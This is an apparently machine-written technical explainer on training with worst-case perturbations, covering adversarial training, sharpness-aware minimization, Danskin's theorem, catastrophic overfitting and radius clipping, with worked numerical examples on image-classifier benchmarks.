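# Training on worst-case perturbations: targeting model errors while keeping gradients valid

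## How does a worst-case perturbation become a training signal?

Worst-case perturbation methods train a neural network by shifting part of its computation (the input, the internal activations or the weights) at each step in the direction that hurts performance most. They then calculate how the weights should change to cope with the shift, remove the shift and apply the change. Researchers developed these methods mainly on image classifiers, first to make them resist doctored images and later to make them more accurate on ordinary ones. Some researchers now apply them to language models to train out harmful behaviour that is hard to provoke with test prompts.

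### The ordinary training step

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. It turns an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives according to its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The network applies the same weights to every input, so only the activations change from one input to the next.

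The loss L(w) is a single number that measures how wrong a network with weights w is on its training examples. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight goes up. As a direction in the space of all weights, the gradient points where the loss rises fastest, so training moves the other way:

w ← w − η g0

g0 is the local gradient, meaning the gradient at the current weights, and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples instead of the whole training set. Backpropagation computes the gradient in one backward pass through the network. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) explains that this makes the computation needed for a training step proportional to that needed for a single prediction.

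The gradient gives the slope of the loss at w and is reliable only for small changes around w. Every method in this family uses that slope to find its perturbation, then computes the next gradient at a different point.

### An inner search and an outer update

The general form puts a maximum inside a minimum:

minimise over w: the maximum, over all allowed perturbations, of the loss under the perturbation

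The inner problem is to find the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer problem is ordinary training, except that it lowers the loss under that perturbation (the worst-case loss) instead of the loss at the unperturbed model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) framed adversarial training of image classifiers this way in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and traced the formulation to Wald's work in robust optimization, the study of decisions that still work well when the data shift.

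The set of allowed perturbations, called the neighbourhood, must be limited. Otherwise the search could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and the resulting "error" would teach the model nothing useful. Mądry and colleagues let each pixel's value change by at most a small fixed amount, as a stand-in for changes that a person would not notice. The maximum allowed size of a perturbation is the radius, ρ.

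Nobody solves the inner problem exactly for a large network. The fast gradient sign method, the approximation that needs the least computation, takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves each pixel by the full allowed amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, a stronger method, takes several smaller steps uphill and pulls the result back into the allowed set after each one. Mądry and colleagues restarted this search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the losses it reached clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based searches wouldn't find much higher losses, though it can't rule out a rare, much worse perturbation. Zhao (2026) notes more generally in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that when a search fails to break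 a model, the model may be robust or the search may have been too weak.

### Inputs, activations and weights

A network with one weight w can show what changes when the perturbation is applied in different places. The network predicts wx for an input x, and its loss is ½(wx − y)², where y is the right answer. The product wx is treated as its activation. The last column below uses w = 1, x = 2, y = 1 and a shift of 0.1.

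| What shifts | Loss under the shift | Gradient for w | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ½(wx − y)² | (wx − y) · x | 2.00 |
| Input | ½(w(x + δ) − y)² | (w(x + δ) − y) · (x + δ) | 2.31 |
| Activation | ½(wx + δ − y)² | (wx + δ − y) · x | 2.20 |
| Weight | ½((w + ε)x − y)² | ((w + ε)x − y) · x | 2.40 |

When the perturbation shifts an input or activation, the weight in the formula is still w. The gradient is therefore correct for the model people will actually use, evaluated with the perturbation applied. Training with this gradient often does not help on clean examples, though. In one comparison from *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024), training on perturbed images raised accuracy under attack from 3.4% to more than 50%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 76.0% to 64.2% or 58.3%, depending on how the perturbation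 was measured.

When the perturbation shifts the weight, the examples are clean and the computation is normal, but the formula uses w + ε instead of w. The gradient is computed for a different model, which exists only during the training step and is never deployed. Training then applies that gradient to w.

Adversarial training also differs from weight perturbation in using a separate δ for each image, because the maximum is taken inside the average over examples. The standard weight perturbation is a single ε for the whole batch, so it has to raise the average loss over many examples.

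The two kinds of shift are still related. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, an input shift δ gives W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ, and a weight shift ε gives (W + ε)x = Wx + εx. Either way, the next layer receives Wx plus an error. Zhang and colleagues take this as an intuitive reason to expect that a model that tolerates weight shifts will also tolerate input shifts to some degree. The algebra covers a single linear layer, so it is only a hint about how a deep network behaves.

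Activation perturbations work like input perturbations but are applied at a later layer. The method runs the network normally up to a chosen layer, adds δ to the activations there, and runs the remaining layers on the result. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) uses this scheme.

### Deriving the sharpness-aware step

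The standard method for weights is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced. Their starting point was that modern networks have far more weights than they need to fit their training data. Many different settings of the weights reach a similarly low training loss, and some of them do much better than others on new data. So they looked for weights whose whole neighbourhood has low loss:

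minimise over w: max L(w + ε), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

The bars denote a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The sharpness at w is this maximum minus L(w), so the objective equals the ordinary loss plus the sharpness. Foret and colleagues also add a standard penalty on large weights.

To find ε cheaply, they replace the loss near w by its first-order approximation, a flat slope:

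L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + g0 · ε

L(w) does not depend on ε, so only the product g0 · ε matters. That product equals the length of g0 times the length of ε times the cosine of the angle between them. It is largest when ε points the same way as g0 (cosine 1) and uses the full length ρ. Hence

ε = ρ g0 / ‖g0‖

and the predicted rise in the loss is ρ‖g0‖. If g0 is exactly zero the formula breaks down, and *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) adopts the convention that ε is then zero as well. The choice of length measure matters here. If the limit applies to each weight separately instead of to the total length, the same argument gives ε = ρ · sign(g0), which is the fast gradient sign method transplanted from pixels to weights. On the image task where they compared the two, Foret and colleagues got better accuracy with the total length.

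This ε is the worst-case perturbation only if the slope of the loss is constant. Real loss surfaces curve, which shifts the true worst direction towards the directions in which the slope steepens fastest.

For the outer update, SAM replaces g0 with the perturbed gradient g1, which is the gradient at the shifted weights. The exact derivative of the approximate objective has another term, because ε depends on w. Foret and colleagues drop that term to save computation, which amounts to treating ε as a constant.

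One training step then runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. Compute g0, the gradient of the batch loss at w.
3. Set ε = ρ g0 / ‖g0‖ and move temporarily to w + ε.
4. Compute g1, the gradient of the same batch's loss at w + ε.
5. Go back to w and update it: w ← w − η g1.

Steps 2 and 4 each need a full backpropagation, and step 4 cannot start until step 2 has finished, so a SAM step takes about twice as long as an ordinary one. To keep the comparison fair, Foret and colleagues allowed the ordinary training runs twice as many passes through the data. SAM still performed better on most of their image benchmarks.

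### One step by hand

The example loss L(w) = ½w₁² + 2w₂² has two weights and its minimum at (0, 0). It is four times as curved along w₂ as along w₁, and its gradient is (w₁, 4w₂). The example starts at w = (3, 1), where the loss is 6.5, with ρ = 0.5 and η = 0.1.

The local gradient is g0 = (3, 4), which has length 5. Scaling it to length 0.5 gives ε = (0.3, 0.4), so the shifted weights are (3.3, 1.4). The flat-slope approximation predicts a loss of 6.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 9.0 there. The actual loss is 9.365, and the extra 0.365 comes from the curvature. An exact search over the circle of radius 0.5 finds a maximum loss of 9.388, at a shift of about (0.25, 0.44). The one-step answer is very close on this bowl but, as expected, moves too little in the more curved direction.

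At the shifted weights the gradient is g1 = (3.3, 5.6). Applied to the original weights it gives

w = (3, 1) − 0.1 × (3.3, 5.6) = (2.67, 0.44)

and the ordinary loss falls from 6.5 to 3.95. A plain gradient step would have gone to (2.7, 0.6), with a loss of 4.37. SAM did better here because g1 has a larger entry along the steep direction and the learning rate was timid; a larger learning rate would have given plain gradient descent a similar gain. What the example does show is how the shift changes the signal. The entry for w₁ grew by a tenth and the entry for w₂ by two fifths, so training pushes harder against the weight to which the loss is more sensitive.

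### The bound that motivated the method

Foret and colleagues justify their objective with a theorem about generalization, that is, about the loss on new data. Informally, with high probability over the choice of training set,

loss on new data at w ≤ worst-case training loss within ρ of w + h(‖w‖² / ρ²)

where h is some increasing function. In the full statement the second term is

√( (k log(1 + (‖w‖²/ρ²)(1 + √(log n / k))²) + 4 log(n/p) + lower-order terms) / (n − 1) )

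for a network with k weights, n training examples and a probability p that the bound fails. The radius pulls in both directions. A larger ρ raises the worst-case loss and shrinks the second term.

The proof starts from a PAC-Bayes bound, an existing type of result that limits the average loss on new data of a model with randomly jittered weights. The limit is the jittered model's average training loss plus a penalty that grows as the jittered weights move away from a distribution fixed before seeing the data. Foret and colleagues jitter w with Gaussian noise and assume that this does not lower the loss on new data, which they expect to hold at the end of training, though not for every w. If the noise is the right size, the jittered weights are almost always within distance ρ of w, so their average training loss is at most the worst training loss within ρ, plus a small correction. Substituting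 the worst loss for the average completes the proof.

The worst case thus enters the derivation only at the last step, where it loosens the bound. In *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) therefore object that the theorem doesn't explain SAM's success. If it did, training with random noise should work at least as well, and so should searching for one ε that raises the loss on the entire training set. In their experiments, neither improved accuracy much. Searching for a separate ε on each batch of 128 examples did help, but when they extended the bound to cover that version, it was the loosest of the three.

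The proof concerns a loss between 0 and 1, so a bound above 1 excludes nothing. Foret and colleagues note that this happens whenever ‖w‖² exceeds ρ²(exp(4n/k) − 1). For a network with 10 million weights, 50,000 training examples and ρ = 0.05, the threshold is a weight norm ‖w‖ of about 0.007, and any useful network of that size has a far larger norm. They also replaced h with the standard penalty on large weights, because the form of h depends heavily on details of the proof. The theorem is a reasonable motive for trying the method, but it doesn't explain why the method works.

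### What a larger neighbourhood costs

A larger ρ widens the search, which can only make the worst case worse, so it exposes errors that a smaller ρ would miss. But g1 then comes from a model less like the one being trained. *Stationarity Floors and Vanishing Perturbations in Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Adly and Le, 2026) uses a standard bound on the difference between g1 and g0, which is at most Cρ if the curvature of the loss never exceeds C. The relative gradient error is this difference divided by the length of g0, so it is at most Cρ/‖g0‖. The same bowl, again starting from (3, 1) with η = 0.1, shows both effects.

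| ρ | Loss at w + ε | g1 | Relative gradient error | Ordinary loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 4.37 |
| 0.5 | 9.4 | (3.3, 5.6) | 0.33 | 3.95 |
| 5 | 68 | (6, 20) | 3.3 | 4.88 |
| 10 | 202.5 | (9, 36) | 6.5 | 15.73 |

At ρ = 10 the search finds a very high loss, and the resulting update more than doubles the ordinary loss. A fixed radius can also become too large during training, because g0 shrinks near a minimum while the shift keeps its length. From (0.03, 0.01), close to the minimum, the modest radius of 0.5 gives a relative gradient error of about 33, and a single step raises the ordinary loss from 0.00065 to 0.047.

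## Is the gradient at the perturbed point the right one for lowering the worst-case loss?

With a large radius, an update can raise the ordinary loss. But SAM and adversarial training aim to lower the worst-case loss, and the gradient at the perturbed point is exactly right for that when the search finds the true worst perturbation and no other perturbation is equally bad. Practical training rarely meets both conditions. Failing to meet them seems to do little harm when the weights are perturbed, but when the inputs are perturbed, it can keep the training from achieving anything it was meant to.

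### When the gradient is exact

The worst-case loss is awkward to differentiate because the worst perturbation changes as w changes. Danskin's theorem, from 1966, deals with this. It requires a closed and bounded neighbourhood, and a loss whose gradient with respect to w exists and varies continuously with both w and the perturbation. In the form that Cevher (2023) gives in the lecture slides *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, a small move of w in a direction d changes the worst-case loss at the rate

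max, over all worst perturbations, of d · (the gradient for w under that perturbation)

If there is only one worst perturbation, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to w is the gradient of the perturbed loss with that perturbation held fixed.

Holding the perturbation fixed is valid because it maximizes the loss. If the worst weight perturbation ε within distance ρ lies on the boundary, the gradient there must point straight outwards, along ε, since otherwise ε could move along the boundary to a higher loss. When w changes slightly, ε moves along the boundary at right angles to the gradient, so this movement has no first-order effect on the loss.

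SAM takes one uphill step and usually stops near the maximum instead of at it. The gradient g1 is then not quite parallel to ε, so the change in ε with w affects the loss, and SAM drops the term for this effect. The bowl from the previous section, L(w) = ½w₁² + 2w₂² at w = (3, 1) with ρ = 0.5, is simple enough that we can compare the candidates with the exact answer.

| Gradient | Value | Angle from the exact gradient |
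|---|---|---|
| Local gradient, g0 | (3.00, 4.00) | 7.4° |
| SAM's gradient, g1 | (3.30, 5.60) | 1.0° |
| g1 plus the dropped term | (3.24, 5.77) | 0.2° |
| Exact gradient of the worst-case loss | (3.25, 5.74) | 0° |

SAM's error is small here, and restoring the dropped term removes most of it. But when Foret and colleagues included the term in training a real network, performance got worse. Standard software can compute the term without building the full matrix of second derivatives. They called the result surprising and wanted further work on it. It is only one early experiment, but it is some evidence against the view that SAM works because it minimises the worst-case loss accurately.

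The theorem also doesn't cover functions with kinks, where no gradient exists, and many networks contain such functions. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a more general version that covers them, but it still requires the perturbation that actually maximizes the loss. The gradient at another perturbation can be zero even when the worst-case loss could still be lowered, and training then stalls.

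The theorem is also limited to very small updates. On the same bowl with ρ = 10, the exact worst-case loss at (3, 1) is about 248. A step against its exact gradient with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the loss to about 229. With a learning rate of 0.1, the loss rises to about 362, because the step moves w₂ from 1 to −3.4 and the worst perturbation then points toward negative w₂ instead of positive w₂.

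### Computed in one place, applied in another

Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, warn that SAM's update may not lower the worst-case loss, because SAM takes the gradient at the estimated maximum but applies it at w. As an extreme case, they note that a gradient taken arbitrarily far from w carries almost no information about the loss around w.

The warning is right about estimated maxima but too broad if it covers every gradient computed away from w. If ε is the exact, unique worst perturbation, Danskin's theorem guarantees that a small enough step against the gradient at w + ε lowers the worst-case loss at w, even for a large ρ. The step may not lower the ordinary loss. The guarantee no longer holds when ε is only approximately the worst perturbation, as it nearly always is in SAM.

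To explain why SAM's gradient g1 works, Chen and Zhou treat it as an arrow starting at w and check how well it points towards the highest loss in the neighbourhood. This check is sensible because, at an exact maximum on the boundary, the gradient points in the same direction as the arrow from w to that maximum. They plotted the loss around w at various moments during the training of several image classifiers, and found that g1 consistently pointed closer to the high-loss region than g0 did, though often only roughly. Its accuracy also varied a good deal during training.

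They back this up with a proposition. Suppose that

- a second-order approximation describes the loss around w,
- the Hessian H (the matrix of second derivatives) is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction,
- g0 is not zero, and g1 is not parallel to it.

Then there is a distance ρ₀ such that, for every distance ρₘ greater than ρ₀,

L(w + ρₘ g1/‖g1‖) > L(w + ρₘ g0/‖g0‖)

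and some combination αg1 + (1 − α)g0 points to a higher loss still. Close to w, the slope decides which direction is worse, and g0 is the steepest direction by definition. Further out, curvature takes over, because its contribution grows with the square of the distance. To first order g1 equals g0 + ρHg0/‖g0‖, and multiplying by H stretches the most curved directions most, so g1 leans towards them. On the bowl, ρ₀ is about 0.2, well inside the radius of 0.5.

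The proposition's conditions are hard to meet. H is rarely positive definite, because the loss of a real network typically curves downwards in at least some directions during training. ρₘ also has to be large enough for curvature to outweigh slope, yet small enough for the second-order approximation to hold, and the proposition doesn't guarantee that any distance satisfies both. Chen and Zhou answer that moderate distances are enough in practice, and their measurements are better evidence than the proposition. They measured the loss in both directions during training and found it higher along g1 once ρₘ was fairly large.

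### Why more uphill steps don't help

Chen and Zhou explain how SAM can do worse with several smaller uphill steps than with one, even though the smaller steps ought to find the maximum more accurately. If the uphill path bends, each new gradient is a good guide from the point just before it. But SAM applies the last gradient at w, and from there it may point towards a fairly flat region. They demonstrate this on an artificial loss surface with two weights.

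The evidence from real networks is weaker. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer image classifier) reached 80.93% accuracy with one uphill step, 80.91% with two and 80.65% with four. The last drop is about one standard deviation. Tiwary and Aananth (2024), in *1st-Order Magic*, trained a larger network on CIFAR-10, the ten-class version, and got 97.3% with one, two or three steps and 97.4% with five. They write in their abstract that better approximations worsen generalization, but these accuracies don't show that.

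Measured sharpness was higher after multi-step training, between 0.0081 and 0.0096 compared with 0.0048 for one step. The error bars are wide, and the measurement favours the one-step run because it used a single uphill step, the same search that run had trained against. In both papers, each of the k steps had length ρ/k, so a path that bends ends inside the boundary, and the multi-step search may not reach as far as a single step. I would read the results differently if multi-step SAM lost accuracy by a wide margin somewhere, but on these numbers the extra steps add time and bring no benefit.

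Chen and Zhou's remedy, explicit sharpness-aware minimization (XSAM), looks for the maximum directly. It considers the plane spanned by the gradient at the last uphill point and the direction from w to that point. It computes the loss at distance ρₘ from w in 20 to 40 directions in that plane, including some that turn further than SAM's gradient does. It then steps in the opposite direction to the one with the highest loss, as far as SAM would have stepped.

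Searching at every update would be slow, but the best angle between the two directions changes little during training, so XSAM repeats the search only once per epoch (one pass through the training data). Chen and Zhou estimate that this adds at most about 2.5% to the computation. Training the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 took 2.43 hours instead of 2.40.

XSAM's gains over SAM are consistent but mostly small. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 80.93% to 81.24%. Ordinary training reached 78.55%, so most of the improvement over it came from SAM. On the much larger ImageNet, a 50-layer network went from 77.04% to 77.22%. The ResNet-18 gained more on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, going from 62.81% to 63.82%. XSAM also kept its accuracy with more uphill steps, reaching 81.44% with two and 81.37% with four on CIFAR-100. It has an extra setting to tune, ρₘ, which could account for part of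 the smaller gains.

So pointing the perturbation more accurately at the maximum seems to help a little. But keeping the dropped term should also have made the update more accurate, and it worsened results in the one experiment that tested it. Accuracy in solving SAM's stated problem explains at most part of its success.

### When several perturbations are equally bad

Danskin's theorem gives a gradient only if the worst perturbation is unique. In an appendix to their paper on adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues went further and claimed that a nonzero gradient at any one of the worst perturbations gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproves this with a counterexample. The update can raise the worst-case loss whatever the learning rate.

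Cevher, a co-author of that paper, gives a one-weight version in the lecture slides. The loss is wδ, where δ can be anywhere between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |w|. At w = 0 every δ gives a loss of zero, so every δ is a worst perturbation. At δ = 1, the gradient for w is 1. Stepping against it makes w negative, which raises the worst-case loss above zero.

In that example w was already at the minimum, so no step could have helped. The problem is more serious with two weights. Let the loss be w₁ + 2δw₂, with δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is w₁ + 2|w₂|. When w₂ = 0, every δ gives the same loss. The gradient at δ = 1 is (1, 2), and a step of size η against it changes w₁ by −η and w₂ by −2η, which raises the worst-case loss by 3η. Choosing δ = −1 raises it by the same amount. Lowering w₁ alone would have reduced the loss under every δ. The gradient at a single worst perturbation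 doesn't give this direction, because it also includes a change in w₂ that lowers the loss under that perturbation but raises it under the opposite one.

Exact ties are probably rare in a trained network, but near-ties look common. In the seminar slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher plots searches for the worst image perturbation from different random starting points. The searches reach similar losses, as they did in the restarts by Mądry and colleagues, but the perturbations they find are far apart. One of them is still slightly worse than the others, so the theorem applies. But an update of ordinary size can easily change which one is worst, and then the update behaves much as it would in a tie.

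Latorre and colleagues therefore compute many strong perturbations and look for a direction that lowers the loss under all of them, which they call Danskin's descent direction. On CIFAR-10, they found that using it raised robustness faster than standard adversarial training early on, in networks with smooth activation functions and without batch normalization, a common rescaling of activations. Standard adversarial training still did better in the kind of network people normally use, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain why.

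In practice, ties seem to do little harm. Cevher says so in the lecture, and *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that adversarial training works well even though the theorem doesn't strictly apply to an inexact search. Mądry and colleagues had also offered a more modest argument that holds up better against the counterexample. If the search finds a real adversarial example, training on it lowers the loss on that example, which is some progress. But a model can make this kind of progress without becoming robust.

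### Catastrophic overfitting

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack on images, finds a bad perturbation only if the slope of the loss stays roughly constant from the clean image to the edge of the neighbourhood. Training lowers the loss at whatever point the attack reaches. This can make the model robust throughout the neighbourhood, or it can bend the loss surface so that the slope at the clean image no longer leads the attack to the dangerous perturbations that remain.

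Researchers call the resulting collapse catastrophic overfitting. Cevher's lecture includes the following CIFAR-10 results at the end of training. PGD-10 is projected gradient descent with ten steps.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on clean images | Under FGSM | Under PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 75.43% | 94.22% | 1.49% |
| PGD-10 | 83.21% | 47.39% | 39.90% |

The FGSM-trained model did far better on perturbed images than on clean ones, so the perturbation was helping it. The same training had reached 42.64% accuracy under PGD-10 at its best.

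Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10, allowing each pixel to change by 8/255 of its range. Accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Pan then repeated the training, saving the weights every 100 batches. Over the 100 batches in which the collapse began, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions dropped from 0.82 to 0.00 over the same batches, so the one-step attack was by then perpendicular to the direction found by the stronger PGD attack.

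The collapse has some early signs. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, beforehand, a few of the supposedly worst-case images already have a lower loss than their clean originals. Discouraging such images during training prevented the collapse in its experiments. Pan saw the cosine fall from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed. Checking only once per epoch would miss this change.

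Pan's explanation, the newest, is that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss but greatly reduces robustness. Pan kept a running average of recent weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse (44–46% accuracy under PGD-10). Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed 69–77% of the robustness, and the training loss was no lower at the collapsed end. If the training loss is almost flat along this line, its gradient has almost no component that would push the weights back, and noise can carry them further. The gradient is therefore valid for the loss under the one-step attack but hardly reflects the worst-case loss.

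This suggested resetting the weights to their running average whenever PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 percentage points below its best. Pan added this reset to a stronger one-step method, which also penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of four runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. The runs with the reset averaged 50.45% accuracy against AutoAttack, a demanding suite of attacks, about the same as the 50.49% of a multi-step method that also averages weights.

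However, the reset never triggered in three of those four runs, so the evidence for it comes mainly from the fourth, where it triggered three times. Pan also notes that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset fails with plain FGSM training because the average eventually drifts there too.

Older remedies mostly change the attack. *SORA* (2026) describes some methods that add randomness, such as starting FGSM from a random point, and others that adjust the step size during training. A random start does not always prevent catastrophic overfitting. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one on CIFAR-10 with a pixel limit of 16/255, twice Pan's. Their model ended with 76.62% accuracy under FGSM and 0.00% under PGD-10.

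Zhao and colleagues explain the collapse differently. They compare it to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a model give a particular answer. An FGSM perturbation depends on the image's correct label, so it can carry a trace of that label, and the model can learn to use the trace instead of the picture. This would explain why the perturbation helps the model. To test the idea, they added a training term that pushes perturbations away from the average pattern for their class, and the model kept 33.99% accuracy under PGD-10.

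The two accounts could both be partly right, since Pan describes how the weights move away from a robust solution and Zhao and colleagues describe what the model has learned by then. They differ on the role of the training loss. In the run by Zhao and colleagues, accuracy under FGSM was 34.31% when the model was most robust and more than doubled by the end, which is hard to reconcile with a training loss that barely changes. Their larger pixel limit may explain the difference. But if the collapse happens because the model can read a trace of the label, training pulls the weights towards the collapse, and Pan allows for such a pull in plain FGSM training.

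## How far can the weights be shifted before the update stops helping the unperturbed model?

A SAM step can lower the worst-case loss and still raise the ordinary loss. If the learning rate is small enough, the step always lowers the ordinary loss when the relative gradient error is below 1. Above 1, the result depends on how the loss curves. Where the loss is bowl-shaped, the step usually still lowers it, but near a saddle point or a local maximum, the step can raise the loss.

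### When a step is certain to help

Suppose that the curvature of the loss never exceeds C, upwards or downwards. Moving from w by any step s then gives a loss of at most L(w) + g0 · s + ½C‖s‖². SAM moves by s = −ηg1, so

L(w − ηg1) ≤ L(w) − η g0 · g1 + ½Cη²‖g1‖²

The product of the two gradients splits into squared lengths:

g0 · g1 = ½‖g0‖² + ½‖g1‖² − ½‖g1 − g0‖²

After substitution, two terms contain ‖g1‖², and their sum is never positive if η is at most 1/C. Dropping them leaves the perturbed-descent inequality, on which Adly and Le base their proofs:

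L(w − ηg1) ≤ L(w) − ½η‖g0‖²(1 − r²)

Here r is the relative gradient error, ‖g1 − g0‖ / ‖g0‖. When r = 0, this is the usual guarantee for gradient descent. At r = 0.5, three quarters of the guaranteed drop remains, and at r = 1 none does. *Curvature-Scaled Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Oikonomou and Loizou, 2026) adds a geometric reason for the threshold at r = 1. If r is below 1, g1 makes an acute angle with g0, and its length is between 1 − r and 1 + r times that of g0.

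On the two-weight bowl from the first section, with ρ = 0.5, r was 0.33. The inequality guaranteed a drop of at least 1.12, and the actual drop was 2.55.

Since r is at most Cρ/‖g0‖, the guarantee holds wherever the gradient's norm exceeds Cρ, which Adly and Le call the stationarity floor. Near a minimum, the gradient's norm falls below this floor, and the inequality may give no guarantee.

### Bouncing around the minimum

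The simplest case is L(w) = ½w², where the gradient is w. From w = 2 with a learning rate of 1, plain gradient descent subtracts 2 and reaches the minimum in one step. SAM with ρ = 0.1 shifts the weight to 2.1, computes a gradient of 2.1 there and moves from 2 to −0.1. It then shifts the weight to −0.2, computes a gradient of −0.2 and moves from −0.1 to 0.1. It continues to alternate between 0.1 and −0.1 forever, and r is exactly 1 at both points.

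Adly and Le's remedy is to clip the radius. For SAM, their rule gives the perturbation the length

min(ρ, θ‖g0‖ / C)

with θ between 0 and 1, which keeps r at or below θ. This is ordinary SAM until the gradient becomes short, and from then on the perturbation shrinks with it. The table uses θ = 0.8.

| Step | Gradient descent | SAM | SAM with clipped radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
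| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.064 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0512 |

Once clipping starts, the distance to the minimum shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per step. Adly and Le prove that the gradient goes to zero under this rule for any loss that is bounded below and has curvature at most C. A θ close to 1 preserves more of SAM's original behaviour but makes the guaranteed drop in the loss smaller, since that drop is proportional to 1 − θ².

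They also tested clipping on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a long, curved valley. There they clipped a milder variant of SAM, whose perturbation has length ρ√‖g0‖. The target was a gradient of length 10⁻⁸.

| Method | Gradients computed | Final gradient length |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 87,228 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Milder variant, clipped | 174,433 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Milder variant, unclipped | 800,001 (limit) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
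| SAM | 800,001 (limit) | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |

Clipping removed the floor, but it needed twice as many gradients as gradient descent to reach the same point. Adly and Le explicitly caution against calling the clipped method faster.

SAM's result in the last row is what we would expect if it were bouncing across the minimum. Oikonomou and Loizou show that on ½w², SAM ends up alternating between ±ηρ/(2 − η) for any learning rate η between 0 and 2. For curvature λ, ηλ replaces η. The steepest curvature at the Rosenbrock minimum is about 1,002, so with the test's learning rate of 0.0005 and ρ of 0.00001, the formula gives a gradient of length 3.3 × 10⁻³. So SAM had already reached the minimum and was jumping back and forth across it. Its loss was only 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ too high, which would hardly matter in practice, though ρ was also tiny.

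It isn't obvious how to apply clipping to a real network. The rule depends on C, which nobody knows for a large model, and overestimating C to be safe makes the rule clip sooner. Training also uses small batches, and *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) points out that near a minimum the gradient of a batch is mostly noise. The perturbation then points in a largely random direction. The batch gradient also stays fairly long when the full gradient is almost zero, so a rule based on its length might seldom clip.

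### Why an error above 1 is often harmless

The inequality is sufficient for progress, but SAM often makes progress without meeting it. In the ½w² example with the learning rate cut to 0.1, SAM keeps getting closer to the minimum until it is 0.0053 away, where r is 19. The step with ρ = 5 on the two-weight bowl also lowered the loss, despite an error of 3.3.

The relative gradient error treats a gradient that is too long and one that points the wrong way as equally bad. For a small learning rate only the direction matters, because the ordinary loss changes by about −η g0 · g1. Multiplying the earlier approximation g1 ≈ g0 + ρHg0/‖g0‖, where H is the Hessian, by g0 gives

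g0 · g1 ≈ ‖g0‖² + ρ (g0 · Hg0)/‖g0‖ = ‖g0‖(‖g0‖ + ρκ)

where κ = (g0 · Hg0)/‖g0‖² is the curvature along the gradient.

If κ is positive, the shift makes the product larger. SAM then steps too far in a direction that still leads downhill, which a smaller learning rate fixes. For a convex loss, one that never curves downwards, this holds exactly and for every radius, because the slope along the uphill line can only increase.

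The argument depends on shifting the weights along the gradient. In a convergence test in *SAMPa* (2024), SAM converged, but a version that shifted the weights randomly instead of along the gradient did not.

If κ is negative, the shift works against the update. The product becomes negative, and the update points uphill, when

κ < −‖g0‖ / ρ

So the update is harmful when the gradient is small, the radius is large and the loss curves downwards. If the loss curves upwards, a small gradient only leads to bouncing.

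### Saddle points and false minima

At a saddle point the gradient is zero, but the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. The loss L(w) = ½w₁² − ½w₂² has a saddle point at (0, 0). If training has reached (0, 0.05) and the learning rate is 0.1, gradient descent moves the weights away from the saddle, to (0, 0.055). SAM with ρ = 0.1 first shifts the weights uphill, which takes them over the crest at w₂ = 0 to (0, −0.05). The gradient there points in the opposite direction to the gradient at the original weights, so SAM's update moves those weights to (0, 0.045), closer to the saddle. From (0, 0.2), SAM would move away from the saddle, but only half as far as gradient descent in one step.

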